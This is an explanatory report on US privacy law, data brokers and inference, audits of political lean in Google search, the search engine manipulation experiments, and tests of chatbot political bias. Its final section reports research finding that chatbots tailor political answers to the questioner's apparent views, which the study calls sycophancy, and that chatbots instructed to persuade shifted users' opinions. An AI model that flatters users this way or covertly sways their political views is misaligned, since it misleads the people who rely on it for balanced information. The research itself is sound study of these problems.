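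In a separate lawsuit, Californians accuse Google of recording and reading their calls to customer service representatives through AI software that it supplies to call centres. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reported in September that Google was asking the court to dismiss that complaint too. Callers may not know that a second company's software is involved, and unlike Gmail's users, they have no setting to switch off.

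### Is AI itself a surveillance technology?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that AI is a surveillance technology. Daniel Castro replied in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* that almost any digital device processes information about people, so a definition broad enough to include AI would also include printers and televisions. He thought a technology's purpose mattered more. He argued that wiretaps exist mainly for surveillance but binoculars and AI don't, since AI also finds tumours in medical images and improves crop yields. He suspected that privacy activists were relabelling old complaints about cameras and predictive policing as complaints about AI because they had lost the earlier arguments.

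This is a good answer to the friend of Vance's who called AI "fundamentally a communist technology". Much of what AI does involves no personal data, and a technology that can help a company watch its customers can also help those customers write software. This is also a partial answer to the Gemini lawsuit, because many people want a service that has to read their e-mail to work. A similar point applies to a search for lost dogs, at least while it looks only for dogs.

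Castro's argument is a much weaker defense of Flock or of employers who track keystrokes. Those products are made to watch vehicles or workers, so by his own test they are surveillance technologies, even if AI in general is not. Castro also denied that AI brought substantial new privacy risks, but Schneier's argument is stronger on this point. A general-purpose tool can create a new risk by making an old practice cheap, and almost no one could previously read a million people's messages.

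Castro is right, however, that many of the complaints are more about the practice than the AI. A law that covered only AI would not apply to a plain database of licence plates, which is all a police officer needs to track an ex-wife.

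## What does US law let companies do with personal data?

No single federal law governs what American companies may do with personal data. A company can usually collect, analyse and sell the data unless a particular law forbids it, whereas in the European Union it needs a legal ground before it processes anyone's data. The limits in the United States come from a general consumer protection statute, some federal laws for single industries, and a growing number of state laws. Most of these laws deal with collecting or selling data, and few deal directly with inference, the step where AI probably adds most.

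### Broken promises and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the US has to a national privacy regulator. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries, although the law firm Finnegan points out that traditional telephone companies are outside its jurisdiction.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. An app that promises never to sell location data and then sells it is an easy case, because the FTC can compare the promise with the practice.

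If an app's privacy policy discloses that it sells location data, the FTC can't say the company broke a promise by selling it, so it has to argue that the practice is unfair. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Disclosure helps the company most on the second point, because it can argue that anyone who disliked the policy could have declined the app. The FTC can reply that hardly anyone reads these policies, but it has to persuade a judge. A company that promises its customers very little may therefore face less legal risk than one that tries to reassure them.

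The FTC sued the data broker Kochava in 2022, alleging that its location data revealed people's visits to places such as health facilities and churches without their knowledge or consent, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The data came from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. Kochava settled in May 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, the law firm Willkie (2026) reported. It may no longer sell or share sensitive location data unless the person expressly consents and the data helps provide a service the person directly requested. Consent obtained through a manipulative screen design doesn't count, according to an article from the Yale Journal on Regulation. Kochava must also vet its suppliers, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). The terms bind only Kochava and its subsidiary,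 so the FTC would have to sue any other broker separately.

The commissioners have also disagreed about inferences drawn from personal data. In December 2024 the FTC settled with two more brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. Mobilewalla had allegedly created an advertising audience of women who visited pregnancy centres, and Gravy had allegedly sold data on medical decisions and political activities inferred from people's locations, according to AdExchanger's *Reflecting On The FTC’s Latest Settlements With Sellers Of Sensitive Location Data*. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak supported the Gravy settlement, which also dealt with the company's failure to check that people had consented.

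Three Democratic commissioners, Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, backed a further charge against Mobilewalla, that selling audiences based on traits such as medical conditions or attendance at protests was itself unfair. The Republican Andrew Ferguson disagreed in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He wrote that the FTC Act "does not limit how someone who lawfully acquired those data" might analyse them, as quoted in the National Law Review. He also thought any official list of "sensitive" categories would be subjective.

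Ferguson has a point, because Section 5 contains no such list and a regulator who writes one is close to legislating. But on his reading, the FTC Act doesn't protect people from software that uses their phones' movements to work out who is pregnant, as long as the broker obtained that data lawfully. Trump made him FTC chairman the following month. A former FTC enforcer told Privacy Daily's *Ex-FTC Enforcer Sees Laxer Privacy Approach Under Ferguson* (2025) that Republicans were unlikely to keep the previous view that companies should almost never sell certain kinds of location data. The Kochava order is stricter than that forecast might suggest, although it too depends on consent.

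### Health, credit and children

The main health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them, not health information in general. It protects a clinic's record of an appointment but not a weather app's record that the patient's phone was at the clinic.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that compile reports on people for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. People can see their reports, dispute errors and find out when a report has been used against them. Those rights would address much of Vance's complaint about scores that nobody understands. But a broker that sells the same facts for advertising can fall outside the Act, and brokers commonly write contracts that bar customers from using the data for decisions the Act covers. In December 2024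 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many more brokers under the Act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under Trump.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. The law leaves out teenagers, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, notes in *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won’t Work*.

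Congress has directly restricted data brokers in one respect, with a 2024 law that bars them from selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law fits the concern about foreign governments in Vance's Paris speech, but not his later worry about companies, since it doesn't restrict sales to American buyers.

### State privacy laws

Twenty-three states have a comprehensive privacy law, one that governs personal data across the whole economy, according to the technology trade association CCIA (2026). Counts vary slightly, mainly because some include Florida's narrower law and others, such as the International Association of Privacy Professionals' count, do not, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer Privacy Remains Focus for State Legislators*. Nineteen of the 23 laws are in force. The other four take effect in 2027 and 2028, according to Downs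 Rachlin Martin's *The Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act*, so 31 states have no such law in effect.

Nearly all state consumer privacy laws follow an approach that *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) calls notice-and-choice. A company decides what data to collect and tells people, who can then object to some uses. People can generally see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and most of the laws let them opt out of its sale, targeted advertising and profiling. Most also require companies to ask permission first when the data is sensitive. The laws usually exempt small businesses and publicly available information.

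One shopper at the supermarket chain Kroger used a state law to request their profile and received 62 pages, Consumer Reports found. Kroger's profiles included inferences about shoppers' income, education and family size. But few people could name the brokers that hold their data, and the rights to see data and to object are of little use against a company they have never heard of.

A few states also let people ask for the reason behind an automated decision, check the data used and have the company reconsider if the data was wrong. Someone refused a beer because of an algorithm's score could use these rights only if the state's law covered that kind of decision.

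States have begun to regulate inferences more directly. From 1 January 2027, Delaware will count inferences that reveal sensitive characteristics as sensitive data, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Delaware will also require larger data users to assess the effects of profiling that leads to important automated decisions. MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that companies won't be able to sell sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the consumer requested. The advertising industry opposed the measure.

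Some legislators now prefer banning certain data sales to requiring consent. Virginia moved to prohibit the sale of precise location data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026). In June, WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported that the Massachusetts House voted 146–0 for a bill with a similar ban. But CCIA's November list of states that had passed comprehensive privacy laws that year did not include Massachusetts.

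### Who can sue

State attorneys general enforce most of these laws. Fines are typically $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, and many laws give a company 30 to 60 days to fix a problem before it can be fined. Solove finds that most give individuals no right to sue. California's law lets them sue, but only over data security failures.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers much less data but has had larger effects. It requires companies to get written permission before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. They can recover $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show any further harm. A company that negligently scans a million people's faces without permission could therefore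 owe $1 billion.

Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. One state's law can also restrict surveillance in other states. In 2022, Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, settled a suit under the Illinois law by agreeing to stop selling access to most private companies anywhere in the country.

Critics say the same features make the law excessive. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of about 9,500 employees, because the court counted every scan as a separate violation. In 2024, Illinois legislators limited damages to one award per person. State officials can also win large payments. Texas's attorney general won $1.4 billion from Meta that year under a biometric law that individuals can't enforce. But that takes an official with the budget and the will to pursue a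 very large company, while the Illinois law lets individuals sue on their own.

The dispute over lawsuits has already shaped Vermont's law. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill with a limited right to sue and a ban on selling sensitive data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, criticizing the right to sue, among other things. LaCasse reports in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* that Scott signed a new version in June 2026 that only the attorney general can enforce.

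### A worked example

Suppose a weather app records that a woman's phone is at a dialysis centre three afternoons a week. The app's maker sells that record to a broker, whose software infers that she has kidney disease. The broker then sells that inference to an insurer or employer.

HIPAA doesn't apply to the first sale, because the app's maker is neither a health provider nor an insurer. The FTC could sue if the company hid the sale or tricked users into consenting. Most states with comprehensive privacy laws treat precise location as sensitive, so the company would need the woman's permission in those states. In much of the rest of the country, a clear disclosure in the privacy policy may be enough.

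Fewer laws cover the broker's inference. As Ferguson reads the FTC Act, the broker doesn't violate it by analysing data it lawfully acquired. Delaware's new rules would cover the inference, as would Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which applies to health information inferred from other data and lets individuals sue. In other states, coverage may depend on whether the definition of health data includes inferences. Many states would let her correct a wrong inference, but she would have to know the broker existed.

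What the law allows at the last step depends on the buyer. The Affordable Care Act generally bars a health insurer from charging her more or turning her away because she is ill. A life insurer can usually take kidney disease into account. If the broker supplied the report for an insurance or hiring decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act should apply. An employer would then need her written permission to get the report and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

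The Americans with Disabilities Act also bars most employers from rejecting a qualified applicant because of such a condition, real or assumed. Most state privacy laws, including Vermont's but not California's, add little protection here because they exclude people acting in a commercial or employment role.

The employer therefore faces stricter rules than the broker, but the woman may never find out if the employer breaks them. If it bought the data as a "marketing" list and rejected her application without explanation, she would probably assume that someone else was better qualified.

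The closest well-documented case involves driving rather than illness. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting data on drivers' locations and driving behaviour without proper consent and selling it to consumer reporting agencies. According to the FTC, insurers then used the agencies' reports to set prices and deny cover. General Motors settled with the FTC.

### The bills in Congress

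The main federal proposal is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. It would let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data. Companies would need permission to use sensitive data or data about teenagers aged 13 to 16, while adults could opt out of other uses, according to ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026). The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, but they would first have to give a company at least 45 days to fix a violation, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* notes that the bill exempts employment data, so it would probably do little to limit employers' monitoring of staff. A companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, covers financial firms, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules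 amid state preemption concerns*.

Neither party expects quick agreement. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists nine sponsors for the bill, all Republicans. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 3 June (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reported that by late July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association called the chance of a comprehensive law that year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

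Earlier bills have failed over whether federal law should displace state privacy laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. A House committee approved a bipartisan bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and the leaders of the responsible House and Senate committees proposed another in 2024. Neither reached a full House vote, according to *SECURE Act*, another Wiley Rein alert. Both were compromises that gave individuals a limited right to sue and preserved some state laws. But lawmakers from California and other states still opposed losing their own rules, the privacy lawyer David Saunders told Quinlan.

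The SECURE Data Act drops both compromises. It contains no right to sue and would override state rules that "relate to" its provisions. In its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce favours this wording over "covered by", under which a state rule could survive if the federal law had no equivalent. California's privacy agency objects that the bill would cancel rights under the state's Delete Act, Legis1 reports. The Delete Act lets Californians tell every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request. The bill would also curtail or end private suits in Illinois, according to Power 107's *SECURE Data Act offers ‘clear, enforceable’ privacy rules*.

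Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the bill "protects corporations and their bottom line", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Democrats want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Kerry thinks the bill deepens the divide on these issues (*Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, 2026).

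### Would a new law help?

Caitriona Fitzgerald (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told the June hearing that the country needs a strong federal law built on data minimization, which limits companies to the data they need for a particular purpose. Such a law would limit inference indirectly, because a broker can't analyse a clinic visit that no app recorded or passed on. Data minimization also requires less effort from individuals than notice and choice.

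ITIF replies that strict minimization is costly because it reduces access to data and limits its use. It also expects that letting people sue would lead to baseless lawsuits that discourage new products. CCIA argues for uniform rules because companies that operate nationally have to follow different definitions and consent rules in each state. Solove says the state laws are more alike than different, which suggests the burden is real but perhaps smaller than "patchwork" implies.

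Supporters of the SECURE Data Act say its approach already has bipartisan support. *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says similar laws received nearly 1,500 Republican and more than 1,100 Democratic votes in 20 state legislatures. Fitzgerald attributes the similarity to the influence of big technology companies. Whatever the cause, a vote for a modest law in Alabama does not show support for overriding a stronger one in California.

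Fitzgerald also argues that weak federal rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. That seems right for people in California and Illinois, who would lose existing protections. It is less clearly right for residents of the 27 states without a comprehensive law, who would gain rights that their legislatures may not pass for years. Whether such a federal law would be worse overall depends partly on how many of those 27 states would otherwise pass their own laws. Four states passed laws in 2026 alone.

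In *Personal Information as Property in the Mountain West*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Jim Harper (2026) starts instead from the premise that personal information is property. If it is, a company that takes someone's data without permission has wronged its owner, and courts could apply property and contract law without a new regulator. People could also trade their data on terms they liked. This would strengthen the woman's case against an app that broke its promises. It would help her less if she had clicked "agree" to the sale, and it leaves open who owns an inference. The broker could claim the conclusion about her kidneys as its own work, while she would presumably object that it was about her.

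### What the administration has backed

The White House doesn't appear to have endorsed the SECURE Data Act or any other comprehensive privacy bill since Vance's interview. Duball reported that Trump met two Republican senators on 20 July about a different package, which combined children's online safety with AI rules, but gave no final endorsement. House leaders had agreed in June on a children's bill with some data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026), but Duball found that the bill lacked the Senate's support.

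The government did use powers it already had. The FTC reached the Kochava settlement in May and proposed disclosure of personalized pricing in August, which gives some support to Vance's statement that the White House was "on top of it". Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have gone further on pricing by banning retailers from using personal data to set individual prices, according to Consumer Reports.

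## Did Google search change American politics?

Vance told MacCallum that Google's results had leaned so far left that he thought they had changed the country's political system. Some of Google's critics add that the company did this on purpose, which Vance doesn't say in the quoted remarks. Researchers can test for a lean by collecting search results and classifying the outlets in them. Showing intent requires evidence of what people at Google decided. The effect on politics is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how people would have voted if they had seen other results.

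### Did the results lean left?

Researchers audit a search engine for political lean by running many searches, or recording those of volunteers, and scoring the websites that appear. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) scored sites by which registered voters shared links to them on Twitter. The scores ran from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for one that only Republicans shared, with 0 for one that equal proportions of both shared. After Trump's first inauguration, they had 187 volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and found little sign that Google matched results to people's politics. *Searching for Representation* (2021), a paper on searches for members of Congress, lists their study among the audits that found limited evidence of political bias.

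*Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019) collected more than 4 million links from daily Google searches for every candidate for federal office in the six months before the 2018 midterms. It also scored news sources by who shared them on Twitter. Most were centrist, with a small number of centre-left outlets, according to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*. The pattern was similar for candidates of both parties.

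*Searching for Elected Officials*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), is the audit that best fits the years Vance was talking about. They searched daily for members of the House of Representatives from September to December 2020 and collected 20.1 million pages of results. The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. That is evidence against the idea that Google treated Republican politicians worse, but the results for both parties could still have tilted left by the same amount. The audit also doesn't cover 2021, or searches about issues such as vaccines or voting by mail.

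A study of the 2024 election gives Vance more support. For *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and colleagues (2025) used automated browsers in several states to search Google and Bing for the candidates and for neutral phrases such as "elections united states". Roughly half of the news sources in the results leaned left, by the ratings of the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and between 15% and 35% leaned right. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten most frequent. Searches for Republicans brought up more right-leaning outlets than other searches did, but left-leaning outlets were still more common. Makhortykh and colleagues didn't analyse the articles themselves, so they couldn't say whether the results flattered either candidate.

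The Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against media bias, reports a much stronger leftward lean. NewsBusters' *247-to-29 Imbalance* (2026), published on the group's site, counts 247 left-leaning results and 29 right-leaning ones in searches for Republican lawmakers after the 2026 midterms. That is more than eight to one, whereas the 2024 audit implies a ratio between about 1.4 and 3.3 to one. Part of the difference probably comes from which outlets each team calls left-wing.

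A partisan lean in search results doesn't show that Google caused it. Suppose that outlets with mostly Democratic readers publish 60 of every 100 election stories and outlets with mostly Republican readers publish 25. A search engine that picked stories at random would show more than twice as many from the left as from the right. Google also favours sources it considers authoritative, which helps large, established newsrooms. Jeff Hancock, one of Metaxa's co-authors, explained the 2018 results this way. In addition, the Twitter scale, on which The New York Times scores −0.26, describes the people who share an outlet's articles rather than the articles themselves.

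Conservatives can fairly object that "authoritative" is itself a judgement. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that search engines may have downgraded prominent right-leaning outlets because their coverage of the 2020 election was controversial. If so, Google had a reason other than party politics, but its users still saw fewer conservative outlets.

### Did Google intend it?

Robert Epstein, a psychologist who says he leans left, has made the best-known case that Google search changed American politics. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) cited a leaked video of a Google staff meeting held days after the 2016 election. According to him, the company's leaders promised to use their "great strength and resources and reach" to stop Trump from winning again. The quoted phrase doesn't mention votes or rankings, and the rest is his paraphrase. He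 also cited screenshots from 2016 that he said showed Google suppressing negative search suggestions about Hillary Clinton.

He also said that he shared his monitoring data with three Republican senators, that they wrote to Google's chief executive, and that Google turned off the political bias in its search engine the same day. If this were true, it would be better evidence, because a company can only turn off a bias it controls. But search results also change suddenly for other reasons. On 3 November 2024, Makhortykh and colleagues found that the share of left-leaning outlets in Google's news box was 13.5 percentage points higher for Democratic searches than for Republican ones. The next day it was 17.8 points lower.

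Google denies manipulating results. Amit Singhal, then its head of search, said it had "never ever re-ranked search results on any topic (including elections)" to manipulate users' feelings, according to Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas*. That denial could be true even if the results leaned left, because ranking outlets by authority could produce that lean without any political aim.

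Epstein has been inconsistent about whether search companies try to influence elections. He told Communications of the ACM that there was no evidence of any search company trying to manipulate election rankings. In 2019 he told the fact-checker PolitiFact, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election" (Kruzel 2019, *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*). Four years later he told the Senate that Google had used "subliminal techniques" to shift more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in that election.

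In the 2024 audit, left-leaning outlets were also ahead on Bing, which Microsoft owns. The supply of news and a preference for established outlets can explain that result, but a plot inside Google can't.

Outsiders still can't rule out intent, because they can't inspect how Google chooses what to show. In October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search page, declined to tell American users who had won the 2020 election, although it answered users abroad. Google called this a technical gap, but Molloy (2026) pointed out in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company can check. Leaving out Biden's victory hardly helps the left, so the episode is also a reason not to assume a motive behind every odd result.

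### What the experiments found

Most claims that search results change votes go back to five experiments that Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. They reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters, usually without the voters noticing, and called this the search engine manipulation effect.

The researchers built a mock search engine, Kadoodle, and for the first four experiments filled it with 30 real search results about Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Independent raters judged which candidate each page favoured. All participants could open the same 30 pages, but one group saw them ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw a balanced order. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes, and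 then said again how they would vote.

The first three experiments each had 102 participants in San Diego. For the fourth, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,100 people online from all 50 states and paid them $1 each. For the fifth, they recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election and showed each voter rankings that favoured one of the three main candidates.

| Experiment | People shown biased rankings | Preferred the favoured candidate before | After | Reported increase | Net change as a share of the group |
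|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, San Diego | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| 2, San Diego | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28% |
| 3, San Diego | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16% |
| 4, United States | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19% |
| 5, India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Epstein and Robertson calculated each reported increase by dividing the number of new supporters by the number the candidate had at the start. The 48.4% in the first experiment therefore means 15 new supporters on top of 31, not that rankings changed the minds of half the participants. The last column divides the same gain by everyone who saw biased rankings.

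The Indian result is the most relevant to American presidential elections because the Indian voters knew their candidates well, as Americans knew Trump and Biden. Few of the American participants knew anything about Gillard or Abbott. Epstein and Robertson argued that a company could do better than 10.6% by improving its rankings and targeting the right people. They reached 12.3% with advice from a local consultant, and 24.5% by leaving out participants who had moved against the bias. But leaving those people out guarantees a higher figure, and a real company would have to identify them in advance.

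In the third experiment, the researchers moved one rival page into the top results, and no participant showed any awareness of the bias. They acknowledged that they had probably undercounted the people who noticed, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and that the effect of the biased rankings might fade within hours. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure makes the effect larger.

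Epstein and Li write in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* that the original effect has held up in several full or partial replications. But in at least one later experiment, on people who already had mild views about five debated topics, the order of the search results did not affect how much their attitudes changed.

### From the laboratory to millions of votes

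Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race. They multiplied the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the percentage increase in a candidate's support from the experiments. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and rankings increase a candidate's support among them by 25%, which gives a margin of 2% of the vote.

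With the 10.6% from India instead of 25%, the formula gives about 0.85%. That is small, but Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than 0.7 percentage points each in 2020 and would not have had an Electoral College majority without them. A search engine that ranked pages as Kadoodle did could therefore plausibly decide a very close election. But the result is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that every undecided voter online sees strongly biased rankings and that the shift lasts until they vote. The audits give little reason to think Google's results were that biased. Wan and colleagues found that in late 2020 Google ranked House members' own websites and social media accounts above news coverage of them.

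To produce his estimate for 2016, Epstein also had to measure how biased Google's real results were. His team collected searches from 95 people, 21 of them undecided, over the 25 days before the election. Online raters judged that the results, on average, leaned towards Clinton. From this he concluded that Google had shifted at least 2.6 million votes, which he called "a rock-bottom minimum", and perhaps as many as 10.4 million, according to The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*. Trump raised the upper figure to 16 million in a tweet.

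The experts Kruzel consulted rejected the extrapolation from 95 people to millions of votes. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies search engines at Northwestern University, said the paper did not explain the model that produced the estimate. Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School objected that it never defined bias. Epstein's team had also excluded searches by Gmail users, whose results were less biased, because it suspected that Google had recognized these users and reduced the bias in their results. Excluding them raised the average bias, and by the team's reasoning, evidence against the theory counts as support for it. Epstein didn't reply when Kruzel asked for his formula.

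He went further in ProMarket, claiming that Google has probably been deciding "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The figure seems to come from the 2015 paper, which reported that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. But a company that can shift the margin by three points changes the winner only when it backs the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

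### What people click

Later research led by Robertson suggests that search engines have less influence. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared the news that volunteers saw on Google in 2018 and 2020 with the links they followed and the other sites they visited. On the Twitter scale, the average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats in 2020 was 0.037 for the results they saw, 0.096 for the results they followed and 0.134 for all the news they visited. Google showed both sides similar outlets, and people then chose the ones they preferred.

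In *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos likewise found that people with different politics may use different search terms but get similar results.

This makes it harder to believe that Google steered committed partisans. It is weaker evidence about undecided voters, who have no side to favour when they click. A small gap between Republicans and Democrats also does not rule out a tilt in the results that both saw.

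Vance's claim of a left-wing lean is therefore reasonable if he meant the mix of outlets, though the evidence is better for 2024 than for 2020. The case that Google intended the lean is weak. Search results could have affected a very close race, but nobody has shown that they did, let alone that they changed the political system. The experiments give him some reason to worry about chatbots, because they suggest that an unnoticed slant can sway people without a firm opinion.

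## Do AI chatbots lean politically, and can they change votes?

Most leading chatbots lean left when they answer contested American political questions, at least when they know nothing about the user. How far they lean depends a lot on who measures it and how. In large experiments, chatbots have also shifted people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had told those chatbots to persuade, while Vance is worried about ordinary chatbots with a slant, whose effect is probably smaller and certainly harder to measure.

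### Questionnaires

Researchers often measure a chatbot's political lean by giving it a political questionnaire written for people and comparing its answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer yes to a question. A chatbot that answers yes is 0.3 away from the Democrats and 0.7 away from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats.

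In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six leaned left on all three. On 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, the models were closer to Democrats 57–63% of the time, rising to 75–82% on the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

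They then repeated the 500 most partisan questions, adding one sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the unidentified questioner wanted, and the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Most also guessed that the questioner was a researcher, pollster or academic. If the sycophancy explanation is right, a questionnaire partly measures a model's guess about who is asking.

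The models may instead have treated the phrase "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. That is weak evidence, since there were only six models and those that started further left had further to go to reach the same conservative answer. Either way, conservatives who tell a chatbot their politics may get quite conservative answers. But the left lean barely changed when the questioner claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, so most people probably get left-leaning answers if they don't mention their politics.

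### The companies' own tests

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions about politics, so the companies have built tests that look more like normal use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

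On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were most biased when answering angry liberal questions.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among those that are could be much higher. If one response in 100 concerned politics, the estimate would still allow for bias in up to 1% of the political ones. The test also left out answers that depend on web search, where the choice of sources could add a slant.

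Anthropic measures political bias with paired prompts, which ask a model for the same kind of help on behalf of opposing sides, such as an essay arguing for each party's health policy. A model fails a pair if it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

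Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which is a problem because Claude was also one of the models being tested. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The test conditions also differed, because Claude had its usual written instructions, which include being balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the scores.

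Even with a perfect grader, paired prompts would miss slant in how a model answers open-ended questions. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, yet argue for abolition when a user asks what the country should do.

### Asking users

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 AI models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

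OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second strongest. Users rated one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. It supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and better.

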